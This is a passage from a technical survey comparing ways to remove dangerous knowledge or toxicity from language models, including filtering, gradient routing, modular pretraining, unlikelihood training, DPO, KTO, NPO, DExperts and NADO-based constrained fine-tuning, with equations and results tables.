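A filter that misses few dangerous documents also removes a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but only 44 percent of what it flags is dangerous. A developer who could tolerate more misses could set the classifier to flag less, which would keep more of the harmless text.

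When a filter misses a document, the document updates the whole network, and the model keeps what it learns. With routing, an unlabelled document also updates every parameter, but the designated parameters have already learned the subject from labelled examples. They are active while the model processes the new document and already predict much of it, which leaves less error to correct. What the model still learns tends to go into the features it already uses for the subject, which the developer later deletes. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Similarly, an inoculation prompt makes the trait predictable, so the weights have less to learn.

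Absorption extends to related text that nobody labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. DEMix, an older design whose separate modules are never active together, did not show absorption. This fits the explanation, since a module that is switched off can't reduce the error on an unlabelled document.

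Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network learns from missed examples by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and then removing Spanish. When 20 percent of the Spanish text had no label, those 144 million tokens could update the whole network. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

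The share that leaked fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny. The mechanism is also partly unclear. Unlabelled Spanish text updated the designated parameters much more strongly than English text did, as the explanation predicts, but the two languages updated the other parameters by similar amounts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

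### Routing and filtering compared

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. A weak filter deleted the articles classified as biology, and a strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the percentage of training compute effectively lost. At 95 percent, an ordinary model would need only 5 percent of the compute to predict the text equally well. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps that restored the original performance on biology.

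| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Steps to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The negative values are gains. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so they spent more steps on general topics and got better at them. The usual objection to filtering is that it lowers general performance, but in this experiment filtering raised it and keeping the flagged data lowered it. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter, and it preserved more of the related sciences than the strict filter but less than the weak one. Whether the extra removal is worth the drawbacks depends on how much harm the last few percent of a subject could do. For dangerous biology it could do a great deal, but we can't tell from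 a model this small whether the difference affects any dangerous skill.

Gradient masking loses most of what the model learns from harmless text that the oracle flags by mistake, because that learning also goes into the parameters the developer deletes. After the deletion, the model also benefits little from negative examples. It is meant to resemble a model that never saw the flagged text, so if the target were toxicity, it would probably be as poor at recognizing abuse as a model trained on filtered data. Inoculation and preventative steering leave what the model has learned in place, so they can preserve useful skills from negative examples, but the trait can also return.

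Routing also makes it easier to offer vetted users a version with the removed knowledge, because the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the designated parameters are deleted. But Shilov and colleagues found that their strict version was poor at biology even before the deletion, with 85 percent of the compute effectively lost. A looser version, which let biology articles update more of the network, lost 30 percent before the deletion and 88 percent after it.

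In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to larger models. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a model with 800 million parameters. Each module was active on its own subject, and the developer could later switch it on or off. One training run replaced the five that filtering would need to produce a general model and four specialized ones. With complete labels, the modules removed a subject about as well as filtering did. A simpler method, training a general model on filtered data and then adding a small LoRA adapter for each subject, also did about as well.

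The methods differed when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels. With its modules switched off, their model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training. Models trained with filtering or with the adapters matched an ordinary model after 85 percent. Even 60 percent leaves considerable ability in those subjects, though part of it reflects general language skills that any text teaches.

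Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters with complete labels, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The modules closely matched filtering at every size, and both methods removed relatively more of the unwanted subjects as the models grew. They have not shown that the advantage with missing labels lasts at larger scales, or that the separation persists after the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

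## Training against negative examples

Ordinary training on a rude reply makes the model more likely to produce it, and filtering removes the reply from the training data. A developer can also keep the reply and reverse the sign of the loss, so that each training step on it makes it less likely. Unlike filtering, this shows the model which output to avoid and in what context. For example, the word "moron" is appropriate in a dictionary, and training against "You are such a moron" lowers the word's probability mainly after "You are such a" and in contexts the model treats as similar.

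### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a simple loss of this kind to stop language models from repeating themselves. If the model gives an unwanted token the probability $p$ in some context, the unlikelihood loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log(1-p)$$

The loss is zero when $p$ is zero and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Its effect depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. A small increase in the unwanted token's own score raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and a small increase in another token's score $z_j$ lowers $p$ at the rate $p\,p_j$. Training tries to raise $\log(1-p)$, so by the chain rule it pushes the scores by

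$$\frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial z_{\text{unwanted}}} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = -p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial z_j} = \frac{p\,p_j}{1-p}$$

The downward push on the unwanted token equals the token's current probability, so it shrinks as training makes the token less likely. The push is 0.5 when the token's probability is 50 percent and 0.01 when it is 1 percent.

A more obvious choice is to minimize $\log p$, which runs ordinary training backwards. This pushes the unwanted token's score by $-(1-p)$ and each other token's score by $+p_j$. When the unwanted token's probability is 1 percent, its push is still −0.99, and the push approaches −1 as the probability approaches zero. A model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so continuing to push this hard for no further benefit eventually damages its other abilities.

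Suppose only four tokens can follow "You are such a" and a developer trains against "moron". The table applies the pushes directly to the scores, with a step size of 1. The two losses give the same first step because "moron" starts with a probability of 50 percent.

| Token | Start | After 1 step, either loss | After 5 steps, unlikelihood | After 5 steps, minimizing log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moron | 50% | 32.4% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
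| fool | 30% | 43.3% | 64.3% | 93.2% |
| star | 15% | 18.6% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| dear | 5% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Both losses raise the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion to their current values, so most of the freed probability goes to "fool". Five steps of unlikelihood lower the combined probability of the two insults only from 80 to 76 percent, and five steps of minimizing $\log p$ raise it to 93 percent. One step of ordinary training on "star" would lower it to 57 percent. Because one negative example teaches the model to avoid only one insult, a developer who wants to teach it politeness has to flag the other insults too or show it what to write instead.

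Welleck and colleagues combined a penalty on unwanted tokens with the ordinary objective of raising the log-probability of the correct next token. In a second version, the model writes its own continuations and training penalizes the tokens that form repeated phrases. An ordinary model trained on Wikipedia articles repeated 44.2 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations when it always chose the most probable word, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. After 1,500 updates that mixed the penalty with ordinary training, the model's rate fell to 13.7 percent. Its perplexity improved slightly, from 25.64 to 25.42, so training against negative examples needn't harm a model's general quality.

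When Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 10 percent of the tokens the model had written, repetition on their validation text fell from 42.9 to 25.3 percent. Penalizing the repeated phrases instead lowered it to 13.0 percent. Part of the benefit therefore came from penalizing the output the model was most likely to produce, whether or not it was repetitive.

Toxicity is harder to detect exactly than repetition. If an oracle flags the sentence "Nobody asked you, moron", the loss penalizes "Nobody", "asked" and "you" as well as "moron". False positives also do more harm than they do in a filter. In the earlier example, the oracle flagged 9,000 toxic and 49,500 clean documents. Filtering with that oracle would remove some harmless text, but unlikelihood would train the model mostly against harmless text. If the oracle tends to flag African American English, the model would learn to avoid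 the dialect rather than just see less of it. These problems may help explain why unlikelihood performed so unevenly in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues, who used very low thresholds.

### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs each negative example with a better response to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ as

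$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big), \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

The model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before this training. The fraction $\rho_w$ measures how much more probable the preferred response has become since then, and $\rho_l$ measures the same for the rejected response. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in these fractions affect the loss. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a judge would prefer $y_w$. At the start of training, both fractions are 1, so this probability is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

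The fractions come from an older approach, in which developers trained a separate model to predict a reward $r(x,y)$, then used reinforcement learning to maximize that reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The optimal model $\pi$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the developer can train on the comparisons directly.

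One step of training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are $\beta$ times the two logarithms in the loss. The bracket combines ordinary training on the good response with the dangerous kind of negative training, minimizing $\log p$, on the bad one. The factor in front is the brake. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the responses grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds between the responses have to shift by a factor of a million before it falls to 0.2, though for responses of 100 tokens that takes a shift of only about 15 percent per token. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate when they removed this factor.

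DPO can isolate an attribute when the preferred and rejected responses are otherwise well matched. Suppose an abusive customer asks about a refund, and both replies begin "Refunds take five days." The preferred reply continues "Thanks for waiting" and the rejected one "Learn to read." The shared sentence has the same probability in both replies, so it cancels out of the loss, and DPO trains only on the difference in tone. Unlikelihood training on the whole rude reply would also make the correct information less likely, and a filter would delete that information along with the rudeness.

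In one of the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a classifier to choose the preferred response in each pair. They compared methods across 22 training runs at different strengths. For any given KL divergence from the original model, DPO achieved the highest sentiment score, ahead of unlikelihood and reinforcement learning. A model could score well by writing enthusiastically about any film, so this is an easier test than staying polite to someone abusive.

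### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response's probability falls from 40 to 20 percent and the rejected one's from 40 to 1 percent, the loss improves, and the other 59 points go to responses outside the comparison. In practice, both probabilities often fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell on its test set after DPO.

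Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show how severe it can be. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

In their explanation, a model scores each token by multiplying the token's vector with the vector of the model's current internal state. Suppose these vectors have two dimensions, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training the model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.2, −1). This raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 0.2 and 1.24. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.04,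 as DPO requires, but the model also becomes more likely to say "Yes". This happens because the subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the little that remains points toward "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the internal states that the model passes through. With $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the sums of these states over the preferred and the rejected response, the score is

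$$\mathrm{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

They sorted the pairs in a standard preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained some in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two responses in a pair did not predict the effect.

They also used DPO with the sole aim of making models refuse harmful requests more often. For each request, they drew two responses from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer. In over 70 percent of cases both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one. Training on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

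The best remedy was to filter the pairs, keeping only the 5 percent with the lowest similarity after an adjustment for length. This prevented the drop and raised refusals above their original rate. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. A developer who chooses DPO to avoid deleting data may therefore end up deleting most of the pairs. The same problem could easily arise with toxicity, since two replies from a mostly polite model will usually both be polite.

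*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to a second cause of displacement, interference between examples. One training step on a single pair moved the probabilities of both responses in the intended directions and hardly affected unrelated responses. On larger datasets, training on one pair also changed the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs, which could make a preferred response less likely. But Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without this interference.

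### Learning without pairs

Most toxic text doesn't come in pairs. A forum has millions of rude comments, but nobody has written a polite version of each. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, give a version of the loss whose part for a bad response is

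$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)\right], \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current model from the original. For a good response, $r$ and $z_0$ are swapped. The gradient from a response is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so it is strongest when $r$ is close to $z_0$ and weakens as $r$ moves away in either direction. Training therefore has less effect on a bad response once it has become improbable, but also if it has become much more probable than before. The second case might limit the damage from some wrong labels, while doing little to correct some of the most persistent bad behavior.

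Cui and colleagues used KTO to teach models to call software tools correctly. They had a language model introduce errors, such as a missing parameter, into correct calls, so the good and bad versions often differed by only a few tokens. With DPO, the updates shrank toward zero and the probabilities of both versions fell, whereas KTO improved accuracy. They argue that KTO avoids DPO's failure because it can weight good examples more heavily than bad ones. But their proof assumes that good examples do get more weight, and the weights change during training.

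Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only bad examples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained it by dropping the preferred response from the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

NPO's gradient is the same as for minimizing $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $\rho$ is 1, and approaches zero as the response becomes less probable than it was originally. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls to 0.02 when $\rho$ reaches $10^{-20}$. A 100-token response reaches that ratio when each token keeps 63 percent of its original probability. NPO therefore weakens the update according to how far the whole response's probability has fallen, rather than how probable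 each token is now, as unlikelihood does.

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO for unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. They tested it on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Minimizing $\log p$ on some of the biographies quickly destroyed the model's general performance, and it began to write gibberish. NPO, combined with ordinary training on the biographies to keep, gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the 200. The researchers judged success by how closely the result resembled a model retrained without the unwanted biographies, which is what filtering would have produced. Negative examples can therefore at best imitate filtering when the goal is to remove a field of knowledge. They are more useful against toxicity, where the developer wants better behaviour than a filtered model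 shows.

### Wrong answers in mathematics

The best recent measurements of how much negative examples help come from mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had two Qwen models attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times. They trained one copy of each model only on its correct attempts and another only against its wrong ones. They then measured pass@k, the share of new problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

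Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only against wrong answers generally improved its results over the original model, whether it had one attempt at each problem or as many as 256. Training it only on correct answers improved its first attempt, but with more than eight attempts it did worse than the original model because it kept repeating the solutions it had already found. On a standard test set, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0 percent of the problems at the first attempt after training only against its mistakes, compared with 93.9 percent after training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses both correct and wrong answers.

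A model can learn from mistakes alone because it already assigns some probability to better answers. The method that Zhu and colleagues use minimizes the total probability of wrong answers, which shifts probability to other answers the model was already likely to give. In mathematics, the likely answer is often the right one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines existing knowledge and adds little new knowledge. Qwen3-4B, for example, could already score 94.5 percent when it wrote out long reasoning, and the training brought its short answers close to that level.

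The same objective also avoids the problem in the four-token example, because the model samples its own answers. If it writes "moron", the oracle flags it, and once "fool" becomes more common, the oracle flags that too. With $P$ for the total probability of an insult, the average push on an insult with probability $p_i$ is $-p_i(1-P)$, and the push on a harmless token is $+p_i P$. At the starting probabilities, "moron" and "fool" get −0.10 and −0.06, and "star" and "dear" get +0.12 and +0.04. A fixed set of comments that contains only "moron" would not push down both insults.

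The role of negative examples is less clear in methods that also use positive ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), saved copies of models throughout training and calculated whether the positive and negative parts of each update moved the model toward its final answers. With NPO, the negative part consistently moved the model toward them. With DPO, on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, nearly all of the movement toward the final answers came from the positive part. On prompts from a different dataset, the negative part first pushed the model away from its final answers and later toward them, while the positive part did the reverse. In the two forms of reinforcement learning they studied, the negative part mostly counteracted the positive part, which may keep a model from settling too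 early on one kind of answer.

Movement toward a model's final answers doesn't show that those answers are good, so Wang and colleagues also tested how each part of DPO affects answer quality. Removing the negative part early in training made the answers worse, as did removing the positive part late in training. Gradually shifting the weight from positive to negative examples worked better than ordinary DPO. The result for unfamiliar prompts is relevant to filtering because Meng and colleagues worry about how filtered models handle such prompts. But both datasets contained requests for help, so the experiment doesn't test how a model trained on friendly conversations responds to abuse.

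### Which wrong answers teach the most

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (February 2026), Di, Han and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from convincing mistakes than from obvious ones. They trained a model to write solutions that looked sound but reached the wrong answer. In one example, their reward model, which grades the quality of solutions, scored such a solution at 3.34, the correct one at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13. They then used DPO to further train three models that had already undergone reinforcement learning, pairing correct solutions with either ordinary or plausible wrong ones. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

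| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible mistakes worked better than ordinary ones for all three models, but they improved on reinforcement learning by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could be noise. Di and colleagues report an average gain of 2.03 percent for the largest Qwen model, but their scores work out to about half a point. Ordinary negative examples had a clearer effect, making every model slightly or considerably worse. Extra negative examples don't necessarily help a model that has already learned to avoid obvious mistakes.

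This seems compatible with the advice of Razin and colleagues to use clearly distinct pairs, because most of their harmful pairs consisted of two refusals, which did not differ in the attribute that mattered. The pairs in the mathematics experiment always differed in whether the answer was right but were similar in most other ways. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring the "wrong" solutions to be wrong, a Qwen model trained on the resulting pairs averaged 27.0 percent on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5 percent for the full method and 33.3 percent without the training. A negative example should therefore differ from its partner in the attribute and match it in everything else. For the polite refund reply, the best partner is probably a condescending reply with the same facts rather than a string of slurs.

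### From mathematics to toxicity

The same math determines how training raises and lowers probabilities whether the negative example is an insult or a wrong number, and the advantage of sampling from the model itself should also carry over to toxicity. Toxicity labels are less reliable, though, because a classifier makes systematic mistakes, whereas a program that checks a sum is almost always right. The experiment with mislabelled solutions shows how much harm bad labels can do in DPO.

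The model's alternatives to a penalized response also differ. A strong model's second guess at a mathematics problem is often correct, but a pretrained model's second choice in an abusive exchange may be another insult, so penalties alone would take much longer to work. They should work better on a model that earlier fine-tuning has made mostly polite, because the probability taken from insults would go to polite replies. Where the model has no good alternative, the developer needs a positive example, such as the one calm reply to the abusive customer.

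Training on mistakes alone keeps a model's answers varied, which helps on pass@256, where one success in 256 attempts is enough. The same variety may leave a few rare insults, and on RealToxicityPrompts a single toxic continuation among 25 counts as a failure. The DPO results of Li and colleagues on models pretrained with 4chan text are more direct evidence that preference pairs can reduce toxicity, but they do not show how much of the reduction came from the rejected responses.

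### A toxic model as a contrast

A developer can also learn from toxic text without training the main model against it. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, fine-tunes one small model on non-toxic text and another, the anti-expert, on toxic text. Both learn by ordinary imitation. While the main model writes, DExperts adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to

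$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{anti}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the expert gives "moron", "fool", "star" and "dear" probabilities of 20, 20, 40 and 20 percent, and the anti-expert gives them 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. With $\alpha$ at 1, the combined probability of the two insults falls from 80 to 36 percent. A word that both small models find equally likely, such as "the", gets a ratio of 1, so ordinary vocabulary mostly cancels out as it does in a matched pair. The text that a filter would discard becomes the anti-expert's training set.

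DExperts works less well when the model almost always picks its most probable token. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested it on GPT-2 Large in this setting, with three continuations for each of 1,199 difficult prompts. DExperts hardly affected fluency, but it lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 63.9 to 56.2 percent. Another method, which uses a trained reward model to favour less toxic tokens, lowered the share to 12.0 percent, with a perplexity of 5.50 instead of 4.18. Earlier tests used freer sampling, which gives a moderate change in probabilities more chance to alter the text. DExperts also requires running two extra models for every token, and like a control token, it protects only while the developer controls how the model generates text.

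## Fine-tuning under a constraint on outputs

Unlike DExperts, the method Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024 changes the main model. It keeps the toxic examples in the fine-tuning set and restricts the model's outputs instead.

### The constraint and the penalty

The oracle $C(x,y)$ returns 1 if a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The developer chooses a pass rate $\delta$, and a model $p$ meets the constraint if, for every prompt $x$,

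$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}[C(x,y)] \geq \delta$$

With $\delta$ at 0.95, at most one response in 20 to any prompt may fail. A model that answers everything with "Thank you" would also meet the constraint, so passing the oracle can't be the only goal. If $Q$ is the set of all distributions that meet the constraint, fine-tuning minimizes

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(p_\theta) + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$$

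The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training data. The second term measures how far the model is from the nearest acceptable distribution, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second term is zero for a model that already meets the oracle's constraint, and any other model has to change only enough to meet it.

This kind of penalty comes from posterior regularization, which Graça and colleagues introduced in 2008 and Ganchev and colleagues refined in 2010. They designed it for models with hidden variables, such as a translation model that must infer which words in two sentences correspond. *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization* (2018) describes the usual solution, which alternates between finding the distribution closest to the current model among those that meet the constraint and training the model toward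 that distribution. A limit on a pass rate is much easier to choose than the limits in translation, where the quantities to constrain were usually real numbers with no natural bound.

*Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (2017) criticizes posterior regularization for constraining an auxiliary distribution that doesn't have to match the model's own. Meng and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. The distribution $q$ meets the constraint exactly, but training only moves the model toward $q$, so its outputs may still fail the oracle's check more often than $\delta$ allows.

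### From whole texts to single tokens

The oracle judges finished texts, while a language model chooses one token at a time. To connect the two, let $R$ be the chance that the finished text will pass if the model keeps writing from a given point. For $\delta = 1$, the nearest acceptable distribution is

$$q^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, R(x, y_{\leq i})$$

When $\delta$ is 1, the method multiplies each token's probability by $R$, the chance of a good outcome after that token, and scales the results to add up to one. When $\delta$ is below 1, the multiplier is $(\delta - R_0)R + (1-\delta)R_0$, where $R_0$ is the model's current pass rate for the prompt. If $R_0$ exceeds $\delta$, the probabilities stay the same. The table shows the calculation for $\delta = 1$ and for a $\delta$ below 1, using the first token of a response with three possible tokens.

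| Token | Model's probability | Chance of passing after it | Target, δ = 1 | Target, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

For $\delta = 1$, the products are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02. Their sum, 0.62, is the model's overall pass rate, and dividing each product by it gives the target. Token C keeps 3 percent of the probability because one in ten of the texts that begin with it is harmless. The model then has to avoid the other nine through its choice of later tokens.

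This target also covers insults that nobody has penalized individually. In the earlier example, "moron" had a probability of 50 percent after "You are such a", and training against it mostly raised the probability of "fool". Suppose a text has a 5 percent chance of passing if it continues with either insult and a 90 percent chance if it continues with "star" or "dear". The target then lowers the combined probability of the two insults from 80 to 18 percent.

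When $\delta = 1$, the penalty is in principle infinite for any model that could write a failing response, because $q^*$ gives such responses zero probability. In practice, the estimates of $R$ are never exactly zero, so the penalty stays finite. The setting that Meng and colleagues call a hard constraint therefore strongly discourages failing responses but does not rule them out.

### The auxiliary model

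Nobody can calculate $R$ exactly, since that would require checking every possible continuation. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller network, NADO, to estimate $R$. They used it to guide a model during generation, first to include given keywords and to make translations more formal.

To train NADO, the language model writes many responses, and the oracle labels each one only after it is finished. NADO then learns to predict the label from every partial version of the response. If 40 of 100 responses that begin "You are such a" pass, the prediction that minimizes the cross-entropy loss at that point is 0.4.

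The estimates also have to agree with each other. In the table, the chance of passing before the first token has to be 0.62, the average of the chances after each of the three tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Meng, Peng and colleagues added a term to NADO's loss that penalizes disagreement. They proved that if every estimate is within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, the divergence of the guided model from the ideal one is less than $(2L+2)\ln\kappa$ for a text of $L$ tokens, but less than $2\ln\kappa$ if the estimates agree exactly. For 32 tokens and estimates within a factor of 1.1, these limits are 6.3 and 0.19. Small errors can therefore add up over a long text unless the estimates agree.

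Meng (2024), in *Constrained Inference and Decoding for Controlling Natural Language Processing Models*, tested NADO on larger models, again only during generation. NADO lowered the expected maximum toxicity of OPT-30B from 0.55 to 0.32. An auxiliary model with 125 million parameters worked about as well as one with 350 million. Perplexity rose from 9.27 to 11.65.

This dissertation also compares NADO with further training on non-toxic text, using results that another team had published for a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters:

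| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.57 | 10.18 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.47 | 10.40 |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 19.87 |
| NADO | 0.33 | 12.11 |

Training on non-toxic text raised perplexity the least, by 2 percent, but also reduced toxicity the least. NADO reduced toxicity more than twice as much but raised perplexity by 19 percent.

### Training in rounds

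The target distribution depends on the language model, which changes during fine-tuning, so Meng and colleagues recalculate the target in rounds. In each round, the model writes responses, the oracle labels them, and NADO trains on the labels. The language model then trains toward the new target, which stays fixed until the next round.

The sequential scheme runs each step after the previous one finishes, while the parallel scheme runs all the steps at once using results from the previous round. The target in the parallel scheme is always slightly out of date, but training is about three times as fast if the steps take similar amounts of time. NADO adds little to the memory required because it has only 8 layers, compared with 32 in the Llama-7B model it guides.

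A fine-tuning set often includes ordinary text as well, and there the main risk is that the model forgets what it knew. The adaptive version therefore applies the toxicity penalty only to the toxicity-related part of the data, $D_T$. Elsewhere it penalizes distance from the original model $p_0$:

$$L = \sum_{D} L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda \sum_{D_T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) + \lambda \sum_{D \setminus D_T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

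The first term still trains the model to imitate every example, including toxic ones, so the penalty has to outweigh it. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 or 10. The model learns what to avoid from NADO, which in their experiments was trained on the model's own labelled output, not on the toxic examples in the corpus. They acknowledge that the finished model may produce new kinds of toxic text learned from the fine-tuning data. Training on filtered data avoids that risk, except from toxic examples the oracle missed.

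### Results for Llama and Falcon

Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model Llama-7B without any general text. They used 50,000 prompts from ToxiGen, set $\delta$ to 1, and used the ToxiGen classifier to score the model's continuations of 5,000 other prompts. Before training, 23.0 percent of the continuations were toxic. The rate fell to 11.0 percent with the sequential scheme and 10.9 percent with the parallel one, compared with 12.3 percent with reinforcement learning and 14.4 percent with NADO applied during generation. With both schemes, about one continuation in nine was still toxic, although the constraint was supposed to allow none.

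They then added an equal amount of Wikipedia text, measured utility as well, and included a baseline that filtered out everything the ToxiGen classifier labelled toxic. In the table, "reasoning" is the average score on four tests of common sense, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama-7B, toxicity | Llama-7B, MMLU | Llama-7B, reasoning | Falcon-7B, toxicity | Falcon-7B, MMLU | Falcon-7B, reasoning |
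|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Filtering | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| NADO during generation | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| Constraint, not adaptive | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
| Constraint, adaptive | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

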